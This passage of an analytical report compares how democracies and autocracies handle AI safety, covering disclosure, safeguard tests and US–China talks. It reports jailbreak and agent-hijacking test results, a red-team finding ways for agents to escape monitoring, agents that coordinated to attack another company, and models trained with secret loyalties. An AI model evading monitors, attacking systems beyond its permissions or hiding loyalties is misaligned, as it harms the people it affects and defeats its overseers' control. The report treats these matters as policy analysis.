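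The EU's general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects people who go public if the authorities did not act on their report of a breach, or if the danger is imminent. China's 2023 rules let users complain to regulators about a chatbot but do not protect employees. Democracies clearly have stronger written protections, but both laws are too new for anyone to know whether an engineer who relied on them would find another job in the industry.

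### What developers test and publish

Many leading developers now publish safety frameworks that describe which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. American developers also usually publish long reports on a new model's safety tests.

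Chinese developers publish less about safety. By one widely quoted count from 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published results of safety tests. In September and October 2026, AI Safety in China reported that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in stages, that ByteDance had created a safety department, and that Moonshot had taken steps to curb the use of its Kimi models for cyberattacks. But CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, noted in its 2026 assessment of the previous version, GLM-5.2, that Z.ai had published no results of its own on that model's agent security.

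The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is the most thorough comparison of developers. Independent experts graded nine companies on areas including risk assessments, frameworks, governance and openness, and none scored above a C+. Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01 on a scale where an A is worth 4, according to eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Meta came fourth. The three companies that failed were xAI from the United States, DeepSeek from China and Mistral from France. Alibaba Cloud, which is also Chinese, ranked above xAI.

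The four companies with the highest grades are all American. But Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that, according to the reviewers, all four had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. The grades also favour companies that explain themselves in public, which is a stronger custom in the United States, so a Chinese company that tested carefully but told only the regulator would score badly. The institute's summer 2025 edition acknowledged that voluntary self-regulation is much less common in Chinese business, and that China relies on it less because it already has binding rules.

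American developers have recently given outsiders more access than any Chinese developer is known to have given. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of employees, according to its *An update on independent evaluators*. METR can publish what it finds, and Anthropic can ask only for narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in November, though it can also ask them to delay publication (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026).

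Such access has already turned up problems. Researchers from METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, examined how OpenAI monitored its internal AI agents and found several ways for an agent to escape monitoring (METR, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, 2026). They also found that OpenAI hadn't been monitoring some of its training runs at all when they started, but it has since changed this. Shortly before this, in July, OpenAI's agents had attacked the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Hiscott and colleagues report that the agents had communicated and cooperated beforehand. OpenAI published an account of the incident. It was one of the most alarming AI accidents of the year, and it happened at a company near the top of the rankings. The public knows about it partly because the company and its critics could discuss it freely.

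Outsiders can examine many Chinese models without permission because they can download them. Concordia, a Beijing organisation, monitors models from several countries this way. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated, and in August that its risk scores had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. Organisations in Beijing can evidently publish unwelcome findings about AI, at least when they are technical. But outsiders cannot use this method to check a model before its release, or to see what a company does with models it does not release.

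### How well the safeguards hold

CAISI, which is part of NIST, published the best-known direct comparison of Chinese and American safeguards in September 2025. It tested models with openly malicious requests, using a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request so that a model ignores its safety training. CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model at the time, R1-0528, complied with 94% of the requests, while the American reference models complied with 8%. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole users' passwords.

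The US Commerce Department oversees CAISI and wants the world to buy American AI, so it has an interest in this result. But FAR.AI, an independent research nonprofit, found much the same in 2026 with a newer DeepSeek model, V4 Pro. The model refused every direct harmful request. According to *Security Stress Test*, attackers with little skill succeeded 98% to 100% of the time when they used jailbreaks, and one public jailbreak written for the previous model worked unchanged. DeepSeek had evidently trained the model to refuse harmful requests but had not fixed a publicly known vulnerability.

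Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 without publishing a safety evaluation. *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* later found the model about as capable as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 on tasks with dangerous uses, but much less likely to refuse requests related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

Some American models also have weak safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports FAR.AI's July 2026 tests of how much it would cost an attacker to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading American models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300. A careless developer in a democracy can release a model nearly as easy to exploit as DeepSeek's, and attackers can choose the weakest model available.

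### What explains the gaps?

The Chinese developers with the worst results work in an autocracy, but they are also short of computing power, trail the leading developers and routinely release their models' weights. Any of these four conditions, or others, could have contributed to the results, and they overlap so much that the record can't fully separate their effects.

Computing power matters because much safety work takes the same amount of it whatever the size of the company. Suppose a thorough set of tests takes 500 chips for a month. That would use 0.5% of the computing power of a developer with 100,000 chips, and 5% for one with 10,000. Closed models from the richest companies also often run behind a second AI system that screens requests and answers, which needs more chips for every user. But a shortage of chips hardly justifies leaving a published jailbreak unfixed from one model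 to the next, since extra training against a known trick takes fairly little computing power.

As the race model predicts, a developer that is behind has a reason to skip safety work. Mistral supports this explanation, since it trails the leaders and got a failing grade despite working in a democracy under the strictest AI law in the world. xAI's failing grade fits less well, because xAI has some of the largest data centres in the world. The company seems to have had the means to do better but other priorities.

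Open weights explain some of the gap in the tests. A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests, ban users and fix faults quickly, while a downloaded model is protected only by its safety training, which a skilled user can remove. Comparing DeepSeek's open models with closed American ones therefore partly compares open release with closed release. Developers in democracies release weights as well, including Mistral and, for some of their smaller models, Google and OpenAI. A fair test would compare Chinese open-weight models with equally capable American or European ones, using the same attacks. If the gap mostly disappeared, regime type would have little to do with it.

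Regime type may still have an effect. China's compulsory test rewards models for refusing questions asked plainly. DeepSeek's V4 Pro refused all of those questions, but a jailbreak got past its refusals. That is roughly what one would expect if DeepSeek had worked hard to satisfy its regulator and had no other strong reason to go further. American companies have to worry about lawsuits, reporters and nonprofits that publish embarrassing results. That pressure may be why Anthropic and OpenAI do better than DeepSeek, but it hasn't had much effect on xAI.

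The Chinese state chooses to allow open-weight release, so policy accounts for part of the effect of open weights. But the American government allows it too, and both have commercial reasons to. Overall, the evidence supports a modest link between regime type and how much developers disclose. It doesn't support a link between regime type and how well their safeguards work, because safeguards differ nearly as much among American companies as they do between the best American companies and DeepSeek.

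### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI risk in May 2024, and later that year the two countries agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. Then the talks stopped for two years. During Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026, the two presidents agreed to start an official dialogue, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The American side also spoke of "standard guardrails" for AI, but The Next Web noted that the governments hadn't publicly agreed on what these would cover. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists AI among the most important issues that the summit touched only lightly.

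The United States and China wanted different things. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminals. Chinese developers release capable open-weight models that anyone with enough hardware can run, so a serious agreement on this would restrict Chinese developers more than American ones. Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University, listed cyberattacks, loss of control and incident reporting as areas for cooperation, but warned against using security as an excuse to restrict open-source models. Cai also said China wouldn't accept rules that the United States had defined alone.

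Officials held the first round of the dialogue in September, as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to continue it and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House said they had also agreed to call AI "super intelligence". *Urgent* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, uses the term "artificial intelligence" throughout.

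Before the next summit, in Shenzhen, Bessent said the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing models (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The Chinese foreign ministry's account described no specific safety mechanism. On the same day, Trump said he opposed global rules that could stifle AI. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

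In these talks, autocratic China has asked for more cooperation on safety than the democratic United States has. That is weak evidence that China cares more about safety, because a country that is behind has good reason to want rules that would slow the leader. China might lose interest if it caught up. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing will not negotiate on AI safety in good faith, and that only the strictest export controls, alongside narrow talks, would change its calculations. American policy in November looked a lot like that, but it is too early to tell whether it works.

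Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that the United States replaces many of its senior officials on a four-year election cycle, so the people who negotiate an agreement may not be there to carry it out. It also warns that without agencies able to evaluate models and define thresholds, support from the two leaders produces "a channel rather than a process".

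The incident channel already has that problem. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it isn't clear which incidents either side would have to report or what it would have to tell the other. If OpenAI's agents broke into a Chinese company next month, as they broke into Hugging Face in July, there would be no agreed rule on whether Washington should use its telephone line to Beijing.

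## Differences within each regime type, and changes over time

Governments of the same regime type can differ widely in how they rule, as American AI companies do in their safeguards. Vietnam and North Korea are both autocracies, but Vietnam's Communist Party has replaced its leader many times, while one family has ruled North Korea since 1948. A state's regime type can also change within a few years, less time than some AI projects take.

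### Rulers whom nobody can remove

The political scientist Jessica Weeks sorts autocracies by who, if anyone, could remove the leader. In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), Weeks argues that insiders in some dictatorships can remove a leader who starts a disastrous war, so the leader has to be careful, much as Reiter and Stam say elected leaders do, but that nobody can do this in a personalist regime. Weeks's book *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014) divides autocracies into four types. The table draws on a discussion of the book by other political scientists, *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 7* (Reiter, Downes and colleagues, 2016). A "dispute" here means a threat or use of force against another state.

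| Type | Who could remove the leader | Example | Country-years, 1945–2000 | Compared with democracies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Civilian insiders | Soviet Union under Khrushchev | 627 | Starts disputes and wins wars about as often |
| Junta | Military officers | Argentina in the early 1980s | 294 | Starts more disputes; war record unclear |
| Boss | Nobody (civilian leader) | Iraq under Saddam Hussein | 548 | Starts more disputes and loses more wars |
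| Strongman | Nobody (military leader) | Egypt under Nasser | 584 | Starts more disputes and loses more wars |

Bosses and strongmen are the personalist rulers. Jessica Weeks said in a UW–Madison profile that such leaders "start more wars, and lose a lot more frequently". They also tend to stay in power after a defeat. Saddam Hussein lost the war over Kuwait in 1991 and ruled Iraq for another 12 years.

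The finding on juntas is weak because it rests on eight wars, four of them Japan's. The four types also cover only about 41% of the non-democratic country-years in the data. New and unstable regimes make up 30%, and the rest include the Gulf monarchies and Iran. In the same roundtable, Alex Weisiger points out that communist states account for over 60% of the country-years under machines, and that they may have avoided risky wars because they thought history was on their side. But his own rough check suggested that the result came mainly from the non-communist machines. Hein Goemans adds that insiders can push a leader into a war as well as hold him back. Goemans thinks Argentina's General Galtieri invaded the Falklands in 1982 partly because he feared that the head of the navy would overthrow him if he didn't.

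Only part of this applies to AI. A personalist ruler can gamble on a war because he will probably survive losing it, but he would not survive losing control of a very powerful AI system. Weeks's other explanations apply better. Personalist regimes tend to select leaders who are more willing than most to use force, and nobody inside the regime can restrain them. Such a leader might refuse to believe that his AI could escape his control.

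### Nuclear weapons

For years, researchers found that democracies and autocracies were about equally likely to seek nuclear weapons. Way and Weeks (2014), in *Making It Personal*, argue that this research grouped together very different autocracies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 8% of democracies, 20% of personalist autocracies and 4% of other autocracies seek the bomb. If a quarter of autocracies are personalist, then 8% of all autocracies seek it, the same rate as democracies. When Way and Weeks separated out the personalist regimes, they found them substantially more likely than any other kind of regime to pursue the bomb.

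Way and Weeks think a personalist ruler wants the bomb to protect his regime, which isn't always the same as protecting his country. The bomb might stop a foreign power from overthrowing him. He also has fewer colleagues who could object to the cost or the sanctions. Their 2012 draft also sets out the opposite view, that elected governments may seek nuclear weapons because voters like them, as many do in France and India. Since only a couple of dozen states have seriously tried to build a bomb, a few cases could shift any of these results.

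In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), the political scientist Jacques Hymans counted seven countries that began a dedicated nuclear weapons project before 1970. All seven succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that had begun since then, only three had succeeded, taking about 17 years. Hymans blames rulers who treat the state as their personal property. They set impossible deadlines, reward flattery and punish scientists for failure, so the scientists stop checking each other's work and tell the ruler what he wants to hear. Around 1980 Saddam imprisoned two of Iraq's leading nuclear scientists, and Iraq never built a bomb. China built one in 1964 under Mao, according to Hymans because senior officials shielded the scientists from Mao's political campaigns.

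Personalist rulers do not always ruin technical projects. Stalin's scientists lived in fear and still tested a bomb in 1949, with help from spies. Way and Weeks note that a personalist ruler can have a highly developed bureaucracy, as Stalin did, whereas Hymans's theory is about states without one. Good Authority's *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* (2016), which discusses Iraq and Libya, defines personalist dictatorships as those where the leader dominates at the expense of formal state institutions. If those institutions would otherwise have supervised the scientists, the ruler may end up with too little control over a project.

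A badly run AI project could still produce something dangerous, whereas a bomb that doesn't work is harmless to other countries. A laboratory whose staff were afraid to report failures might train a capable model and never find out that it behaved well only during tests. The Chinese state has already interfered in at least one AI project. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips, and that technical problems had forced it back to Nvidia's. That sounds more like industrial policy than a dictator's whim, and DeepSeek could apparently say that the chips weren't good enough.

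### China under Xi

Weeks classified China after Mao as a machine. In his 2016 introduction to the roundtable, Reiter concluded from this that China was unlikely to start dangerous disputes over Taiwan or the South China Sea, but much has changed since then.

Insiders could remove a Chinese leader in the 1980s, when Party elders forced out two general secretaries, Hu Yaobang in 1987 and Zhao Ziyang in 1989. Nothing like that has happened to Xi Jinping. In 2018 the legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency, and in 2022 he began a third term as Party leader with his allies filling the Party's top committee. He has since removed two defence ministers and several of his most senior generals. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the highest-ranking officer in the armed forces. Xi had promoted most of these men.

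Xi faces some limits. He governs through a party of about 100 million members that has experienced officials and regularly consults experts. Public anger can also affect policy. The government dropped its zero-COVID policy in December 2022, soon after protests in several cities, although the economic damage and the spread of the virus were also pushing it to do so. In 14 years in power, Xi has not started a war, though China has increased military pressure on Taiwan and had a deadly border clash with India in 2020.

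China therefore looks like a machine in how it carries out decisions and increasingly like a personalist regime in how it makes them. It could build advanced AI well because it has the bureaucracy that Saddam lacked, but whether it took a great risk would depend heavily on one man's judgement. Outsiders can't easily tell whether insiders could still remove Xi, because the clearest evidence would be an attempt. He is 73 and has no obvious successor, and nobody outside the leadership knows whether the next leader will be stronger or weaker.

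### The United States since 2024

The United States fell from 0.75 on the Liberal Democracy Index in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025. Only 36 of V-Dem's 25,464 yearly country scores since 1789 show a larger one-year drop. The margin of error for the 2025 score runs from 0.51 to 0.62, well below the 2024 score. Nord and colleagues write that a fall of this size took more than four years in Hungary under Viktor Orbán and about a decade in both India and Turkey.

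Most of the decline is in the checks on the president. On V-Dem's scale from 0 to 1, constraints by Congress fell from 0.86 to 0.61, while constraints by the courts fell less, from 0.90 to 0.84. Experts' rating of how likely Congress is to investigate wrongdoing by the executive dropped from 3.7 in 2023 to 2.3 in 2025, on a scale from 0 to 4. Ratings of press freedom and civil liberties fell too. The election ratings hardly moved, because experts update most of them only in election years, so the 2025 ratings still describe the 2024 vote. The next scores will cover the November 2026 midterm elections.

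These are opinions, and American experts who dislike Donald Trump may have marked his government down, as Babones suspects Indian experts did with Narendra Modi's. But some of the evidence is easy to check. Trump dismissed the internal watchdogs (inspectors general) of at least 17 agencies. In 2025 he signed 225 executive orders, while Congress passed 49 laws, nearly all of them minor.

The change affects some arguments for democracy more than others. An engineer at a private AI company can still go to a reporter, and a victim can still sue, because neither depends much on whether Congress checks the president. California can also enforce its own safety law unless the federal government stops it. So the pressure on private companies has probably weakened only a little.

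Staff who find a fault in a secret government project, however, depend on inspectors general and congressional committees, the checks that have weakened most. The government may also have lost expertise, since Nord and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 300,000 federal employees left in 2025. It's harder now to be confident that a president would appoint a commission as critical of the government as the one that followed Three Mile Island.

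Courts matter most for state misuse, and they have been the stronger check. In February 2026 the Pentagon moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge temporarily blocked the government's action. A Chinese company in the same position would have had little chance of winning in court. But the dispute was over a company's contract terms, because Congress had passed no law on whether the military could use AI in these ways.

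Any of these changes could be reversed. Nord and colleagues count 44 countries becoming more autocratic and 18 becoming more democratic. Poland and Brazil have recovered much of the democracy they lost, though Poland is still below its 2015 level. For AI, the regime that matters is the one in power when the most dangerous systems arrive, and a country's current score is only a rough guide to what that regime will be.

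### Could AI change who rules?

On 3 December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Within hours, lawmakers voted 190 to 0 to end it. One commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the lawmakers out, and that he had not done so. Coups and other power grabs often fail like this because they need many people to cooperate.

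In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argue that AI could remove this obstacle, even in an established democracy. They describe three dangers:

- **Open loyalty to a leader.** A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that simply obey him.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone at an AI company could train a model to serve them while it appeared to serve everyone. If that model helped to build later ones, it could pass the loyalty on, including to models that the army bought.
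- **Exclusive access.** A few people could have sole use of AI far better than anyone else's at hacking, designing weapons or planning a takeover.

An invented example shows why obedience matters. Suppose a plot needs ten commanders, each with a 70% chance of going along with it, independently of the others. The chance that all ten go along is only about 3%. If obedient software replaces eight of them, the chance rises to 49%.

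Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to train models to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check the models for secret loyalties, and guard against staff tampering with them. They also want companies to publish how capable their models are and how they use their computing power, and they want several independent groups to have access to the most powerful capabilities. They recommend that governments write rules for their own use of AI, require military systems to obey the law, and buy from more than one supplier.

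A coup by AI would require armies to hand over much of their force to software, and armies are slow to change. Several American companies have models of similar quality, so nobody has exclusive access to the best AI. That could change quickly if AI took over most AI research and one company pulled ahead. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI might be only one or two years from taking over this research. Some people want one company or national project to have a long lead for the sake of safety, but that would also make exclusive access more likely.

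The proposed safeguards also carry risks. Sharing dangerous capabilities with more groups makes theft and private misuse easier. An AI that refuses orders it considers illegitimate is harder for its operators to control, and it could misjudge which orders are legitimate, since both sides in a constitutional crisis usually claim that the law supports them, as Yoon did. A president planning to seize power would also control the government's AI purchases, so safeguards that only the executive enforces would fail when they were needed. The safeguards would have to be written beforehand into laws that bind the executive and that courts and legislators could still enforce.

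Requiring military AI to obey the law and checking models for hidden loyalties would be worthwhile even if a coup is very unlikely, because foreign spies could plant hidden loyalties too. The possibility of a coup also weakens any forecast based on regime type, since a democracy that won the AI race might not remain one.

### AI and the police

Governments can use AI against their citizens even when it isn't advanced. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems, each from a different country. It traces each system through ten stages, from the original idea to its current use, to find features that help a government repress people or escape oversight.

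| System | Country | Use | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| IJOP | China (Xinjiang) | Policing | Combines medical, biometric, location and other records; targets Uyghurs |
| Sfera | Russia (Moscow) | Paying metro fares by face | Police used it to find and detain protesters |
| Lavender | Israel | Choosing military targets in Gaza | Reported 10% error rate and checks lasting about 20 seconds |
| Flock Safety | United States | Number-plate cameras | Police give vague reasons for searches, so audits reveal little |
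| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Finding suspects | Officers have wide discretion and few binding rules |
| SlimmeCheck | Netherlands (Amsterdam) | Detecting welfare fraud | Wrongly flagged more applicants who weren't Dutch |

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) is the most extreme of these systems. It gathers data on Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, from cameras, phones, electricity use and even records of second-hand car sales. Officials can also enter religious behaviour, such as donating to a mosque. Its facial recognition software is sophisticated, but investigators found that simple rules then determine who is detained. By many estimates, China has detained a million or more people in Xinjiang since 2017. Moscow's Sfera began as a convenience for passengers, but police have used it to arrest people who had attended earlier protests, shortly before public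 holidays and before any new protest had begun. Israel's army says its analysts check that every target meets legal criteria, but according to investigative reports, they often checked only whether the person was male.

Sania and colleagues concluded that the harmful features "do not map neatly to regime type", although they had expected them to vary strongly between regimes. Police in both democracies and autocracies used data collected for other purposes, and oversight was weak in both.

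The choice of cases limits that conclusion. Each system had to use AI for surveillance, predictive policing or the control of information, and have enough public documentation in English. Suppose 5 of every 100 police AI systems in democracies are abusive, and 50 of every 100 in autocracies. A researcher who picked one abusive system from each would find much the same features in both and miss the tenfold difference in how common abuse is. The six systems also do very different jobs, and a list of features doesn't account for scale. Number-plate cameras with poor audits and a system that feeds mass detention can both count as "widespread data integration". Sania and colleagues acknowledge that six cases can't support broad generalisations, and they left the study of protective features to later research.

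Their labels are also out of date, since they count the United States as a liberal democracy. If American oversight has weakened as much as V-Dem's experts think, the Flock cameras are an example of surveillance in a democracy that is losing its checks. Federal agencies have gotten around state laws by obtaining data from the cameras through informal arrangements with local police. No central authority runs the network, so nobody could easily shut it down.

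The study still disproves the idea that democratic institutions reliably keep such tools out of use. Its evidence on what happened afterwards is more favourable to democracies. Independent evaluators tested only two of the systems, the British vans and SlimmeCheck. Amsterdam published pilot results showing that SlimmeCheck did worse than the existing method, then scrapped the system, the only one of the six that officials have formally dismantled. Britain and the United States were still expanding theirs.

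## What the historical record can and cannot show about AI

Mines, reactors, armies and famines are a long way from AI that outperforms people at most intellectual work. Anyone who uses them to predict how safely a state would develop such AI is relying on an argument with four steps:

1. Democracies and autocracies differed in safety in the past.
2. The form of government caused the difference.
3. The same cause will operate in AI.
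4. Its effect will be large enough to change what governments should do.

The argument as a whole can be weak even if each of its four steps looks fairly secure. If each step had an independent 70% chance of being right, there would be only a 24% chance that all four were right.

### Hidden accidents and missing ones

The best-supported difference between regime types is that democracies disclose accidents sooner. Hidden accidents do not undermine this finding, because it is about disclosure. They do distort accident counts, but in a known direction, making autocracies look safer than they are.

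The shortage of disasters is harder to correct for. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2019) proves that past observations alone can't give a reliable estimate of how likely we are to see something that hasn't happened before. A reliable estimate also needs an assumption, such as how quickly events become rarer as they get more extreme.

AI has had four years without a catastrophic accident since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. If the chance of one had been 53% every year, there would still have been about a 5% chance of getting through four years without one, so by the usual statistical standard the record can't rule out a yearly risk of about one in two. Hardly anyone thinks the risk was that high, but they base that on how limited the systems were, and this reason gets weaker with each new model.

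### Two countries, many causes

Researchers comparing a hundred countries can hold wealth and state capacity constant, or compare each country with itself over time. When Seo and Lee used the second method, most of democracy's apparent advantage in patents disappeared. Neither method helps much when the only countries to compare are the United States and China.

*Beyond Mill* (Seawright 2018) sets out what a comparison of two cases requires. Suppose experts gave American developers a safety score of 70 and Chinese developers 50. Democracy accounts for the whole 20 points only if an autocratic United States, with the same chips, money and universities, would also score 50. If it would score 65, democracy accounts for 5 points and something else accounts for the other 15. Nobody can observe an autocratic United States, so the comparison will persuade only people who already think regime type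 matters far more than anything else.

Seawright thinks such comparisons fail even for two conservative American billionaires. David Koch's political views were much more public than those of John Menard, who owns a chain of home improvement stores. Menard may have feared a boycott, but the two men also differed in family background, where they lived and what interested them, and any of these might be the reason.

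Lieberson's *Small N's and big conclusions* lists what researchers must assume to infer a cause from a few cases: the cause always has its effect, everything has been measured correctly, there is only one cause, and causes don't alter each other's effects. The last assumption looks especially doubtful here. If Singer and Sheehan are right that the Chinese Communist Party loosens its rules when China is behind in AI, the effect of autocracy on safety depends on China's position in the AI race.

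It is more realistic to ask whether democracy changes the odds of an accident, the kind of question Sekhon (2004) recommends in *Quality Meets Quantity*. Fukushima refutes the claim that elections and a free press always prevent nuclear accidents, but not the claim that they make accidents rarer. To test the weaker claim, we would need to know how many plants in democracies and in autocracies received a similar warning, and how many of them acted on it. That is hard to find out because few historians write about precautions that were taken in time, such as raising a sea wall.

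Seawright still thinks comparisons of a few cases can help find where a mechanism operates and what might strengthen or weaken it. Soviet secrecy about Mayak kept engineers abroad from learning about a danger in their own waste tanks. That is a good reason to look for the same mechanism in AI, but it doesn't show how strong the mechanism will be.

### Choosing the right past

Even with good data, a forecaster must decide which cases to count. Autocracies' reactors have had 1.33 accidents with core damage per 1,000 reactor-years, while China's have had no known ones in 600 reactor-years. A forecast for China could start from either figure. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that it affects people who treat probability as a degree of belief as well as those who define it as a frequency. A forecaster therefore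 can't avoid the problem by calling the forecast a personal judgement.

*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) denies that the reference class problem is a real problem, because people construct probabilities with models and shouldn't expect a single true one. That may be right as philosophy, but a minister with two conflicting forecasts still has to decide what to do. According to *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, large data sets help when someone is making many predictions at once, but they can't settle the probability of a single case. The arrival of superintelligence would probably be a single case.

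The choice of which past technology to compare with AI matters as much as the choice of countries. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, suggests nuclear technology as a model if dangerous AI needs great resources and physical equipment that inspectors can monitor, and genetic engineering if dangerous AI is easy to get. Today's best models resemble the nuclear case while a company is training them, and are more like genetic engineering once someone publishes the weights.

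*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz thinks the comparison is useful even where the technologies differ, because it provides concepts and cautionary examples of failed policies. But several of the works acknowledge that there was only one nuclear age and that nobody can rerun it under different governments.

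### How AI differs

Governments ran the early nuclear programmes, while private companies build most advanced AI. This strengthens the democratic advantage, because elections and a free press constrain a company that worries about customers, lawsuits and employees who talk to reporters more than they constrained a secret state plant like Hanford. The advantage would shrink if Washington moved the work into a classified project.

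Harm from AI can also cross borders within minutes, which weakens democracies' advantage. When Britain stopped the sale of milk around Windscale, it was protecting its own voters. An AI accident might mostly hurt foreigners, who can't vote in the country responsible and would find it hard to sue. Harm that spreads abroad is also difficult to hide, so an autocracy's secrecy makes less difference. Swedish instruments detected fallout from Chernobyl before the Soviet government disclosed the accident.

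A stolen AI model can run on any hardware that is powerful enough, whereas a thief who steals a reactor design still has to build the reactor. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports that experts generally put AI companies' security at level two or three on a five-level scale, and that only level five would keep out the most capable states. A careful democracy could therefore end up supplying AI to a careless autocracy or a criminal. Easy copying also lets outsiders test a Chinese open-weight model without anyone's permission. Both effects weaken the democratic advantage, because theft spreads the danger and outside testing makes disclosure less dependent on the government.

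The speed of AI development probably also weakens any safety advantage democracies have. Democratic legislation is slow, partly because it is supposed to follow public debate, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that AI can speed up such social processes very much. Reporters work faster than legislators, so a free press would keep more of its value. Fast change also makes the historical evidence on both autocracies and democracies less reliable. A social science study estimates an effect at a particular time and place, as Munger points out in *Knowledge Decays*, so what was true of regulators and aircraft makers in 2012 may not be true of regulators and AI companies in 2030.

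The most important difference between advanced AI and past cases is that there may be no chance to learn from a first severe accident. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that if a superintelligent system were determined to resist its operators, they could have stopped it only before it became superintelligent.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a democracy and an autocracy each have a 10% chance of an AI accident every year. After its first accident, the democracy investigates openly and cuts the yearly chance to 2%, while the autocracy cuts it only to 8%. Over 20 years, the democracy would have about 1.1 accidents on average and the autocracy about 1.8. But if nobody survives the first accident, both have the same 88% chance of disaster over those 20 years. Disclosure, where democracies have the best record, would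 come too late to help.

Smaller accidents could restore some of the advantage. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) argues that organisations can learn from very few events, for example by studying what nearly happened. OpenAI published an account of its agents' attack on Hugging Face, so developers everywhere could learn from it. However, *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) argues that managers learn less from near misses than from obvious failures, because they tend to count a near miss as a success. Rendall and colleagues fear similar complacency if early attempts to control advanced AI seem to work. They think governments already make this mistake by assuming that nuclear deterrence will always hold because it has held so far.

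### Is the difference large enough to justify a race?

Even if all these doubts were unfounded and regime type did affect the risk of an AI catastrophe, it might not be worth racing to make sure that a democracy leads. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the chance of a catastrophic accident is 10% if an autocracy leads in AI and 5% if a democracy does. If each is equally likely to lead, the overall risk is 7.5%.

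Now suppose the democracy races, which cuts the autocracy's chance of leading to 10%. The risk would be 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 5% = 5.5%, except that racing also makes everyone less careful. Call the factor by which it multiplies all the risk *k*. The race reduces the danger only if 5.5% × *k* is less than 7.5%, so *k* has to be below about 1.36. In general the threshold is

(*pa* + (1 − *p*)*d*) / (*qa* + (1 − *q*)*d*)

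where *a* and *d* are the risks if an autocracy or a democracy leads, *p* is the autocracy's chance of leading without a race, and *q* is its chance with one.

| Risk if an autocracy leads | Risk if a democracy leads | Autocracy's chance of leading, no race | Autocracy's chance of leading, race | Race pays if *k* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 50% | 10% | 1.36 |
| 20% | 5% | 50% | 10% | 1.92 |
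| 6% | 5% | 50% | 10% | 1.08 |
| 10% | 5% | 20% | 10% | 1.09 |
| 10% | 5% | 50% | 30% | 1.15 |
| 5% | 10% | 50% | 10% | 0.79 |

Doubling both risks doesn't change the threshold, because only their ratio matters. The threshold can never be higher than that ratio. If an autocracy is twice as dangerous, a race that doubles the risk isn't worthwhile, even if it turns certain defeat into certain victory. The fourth row may be closest to the present, since the United States is already ahead, and a country that would probably lead anyway gains little by racing. In the last row, autocracies are safer leaders, so a democracy's race would have to reduce the risk to be worthwhile.

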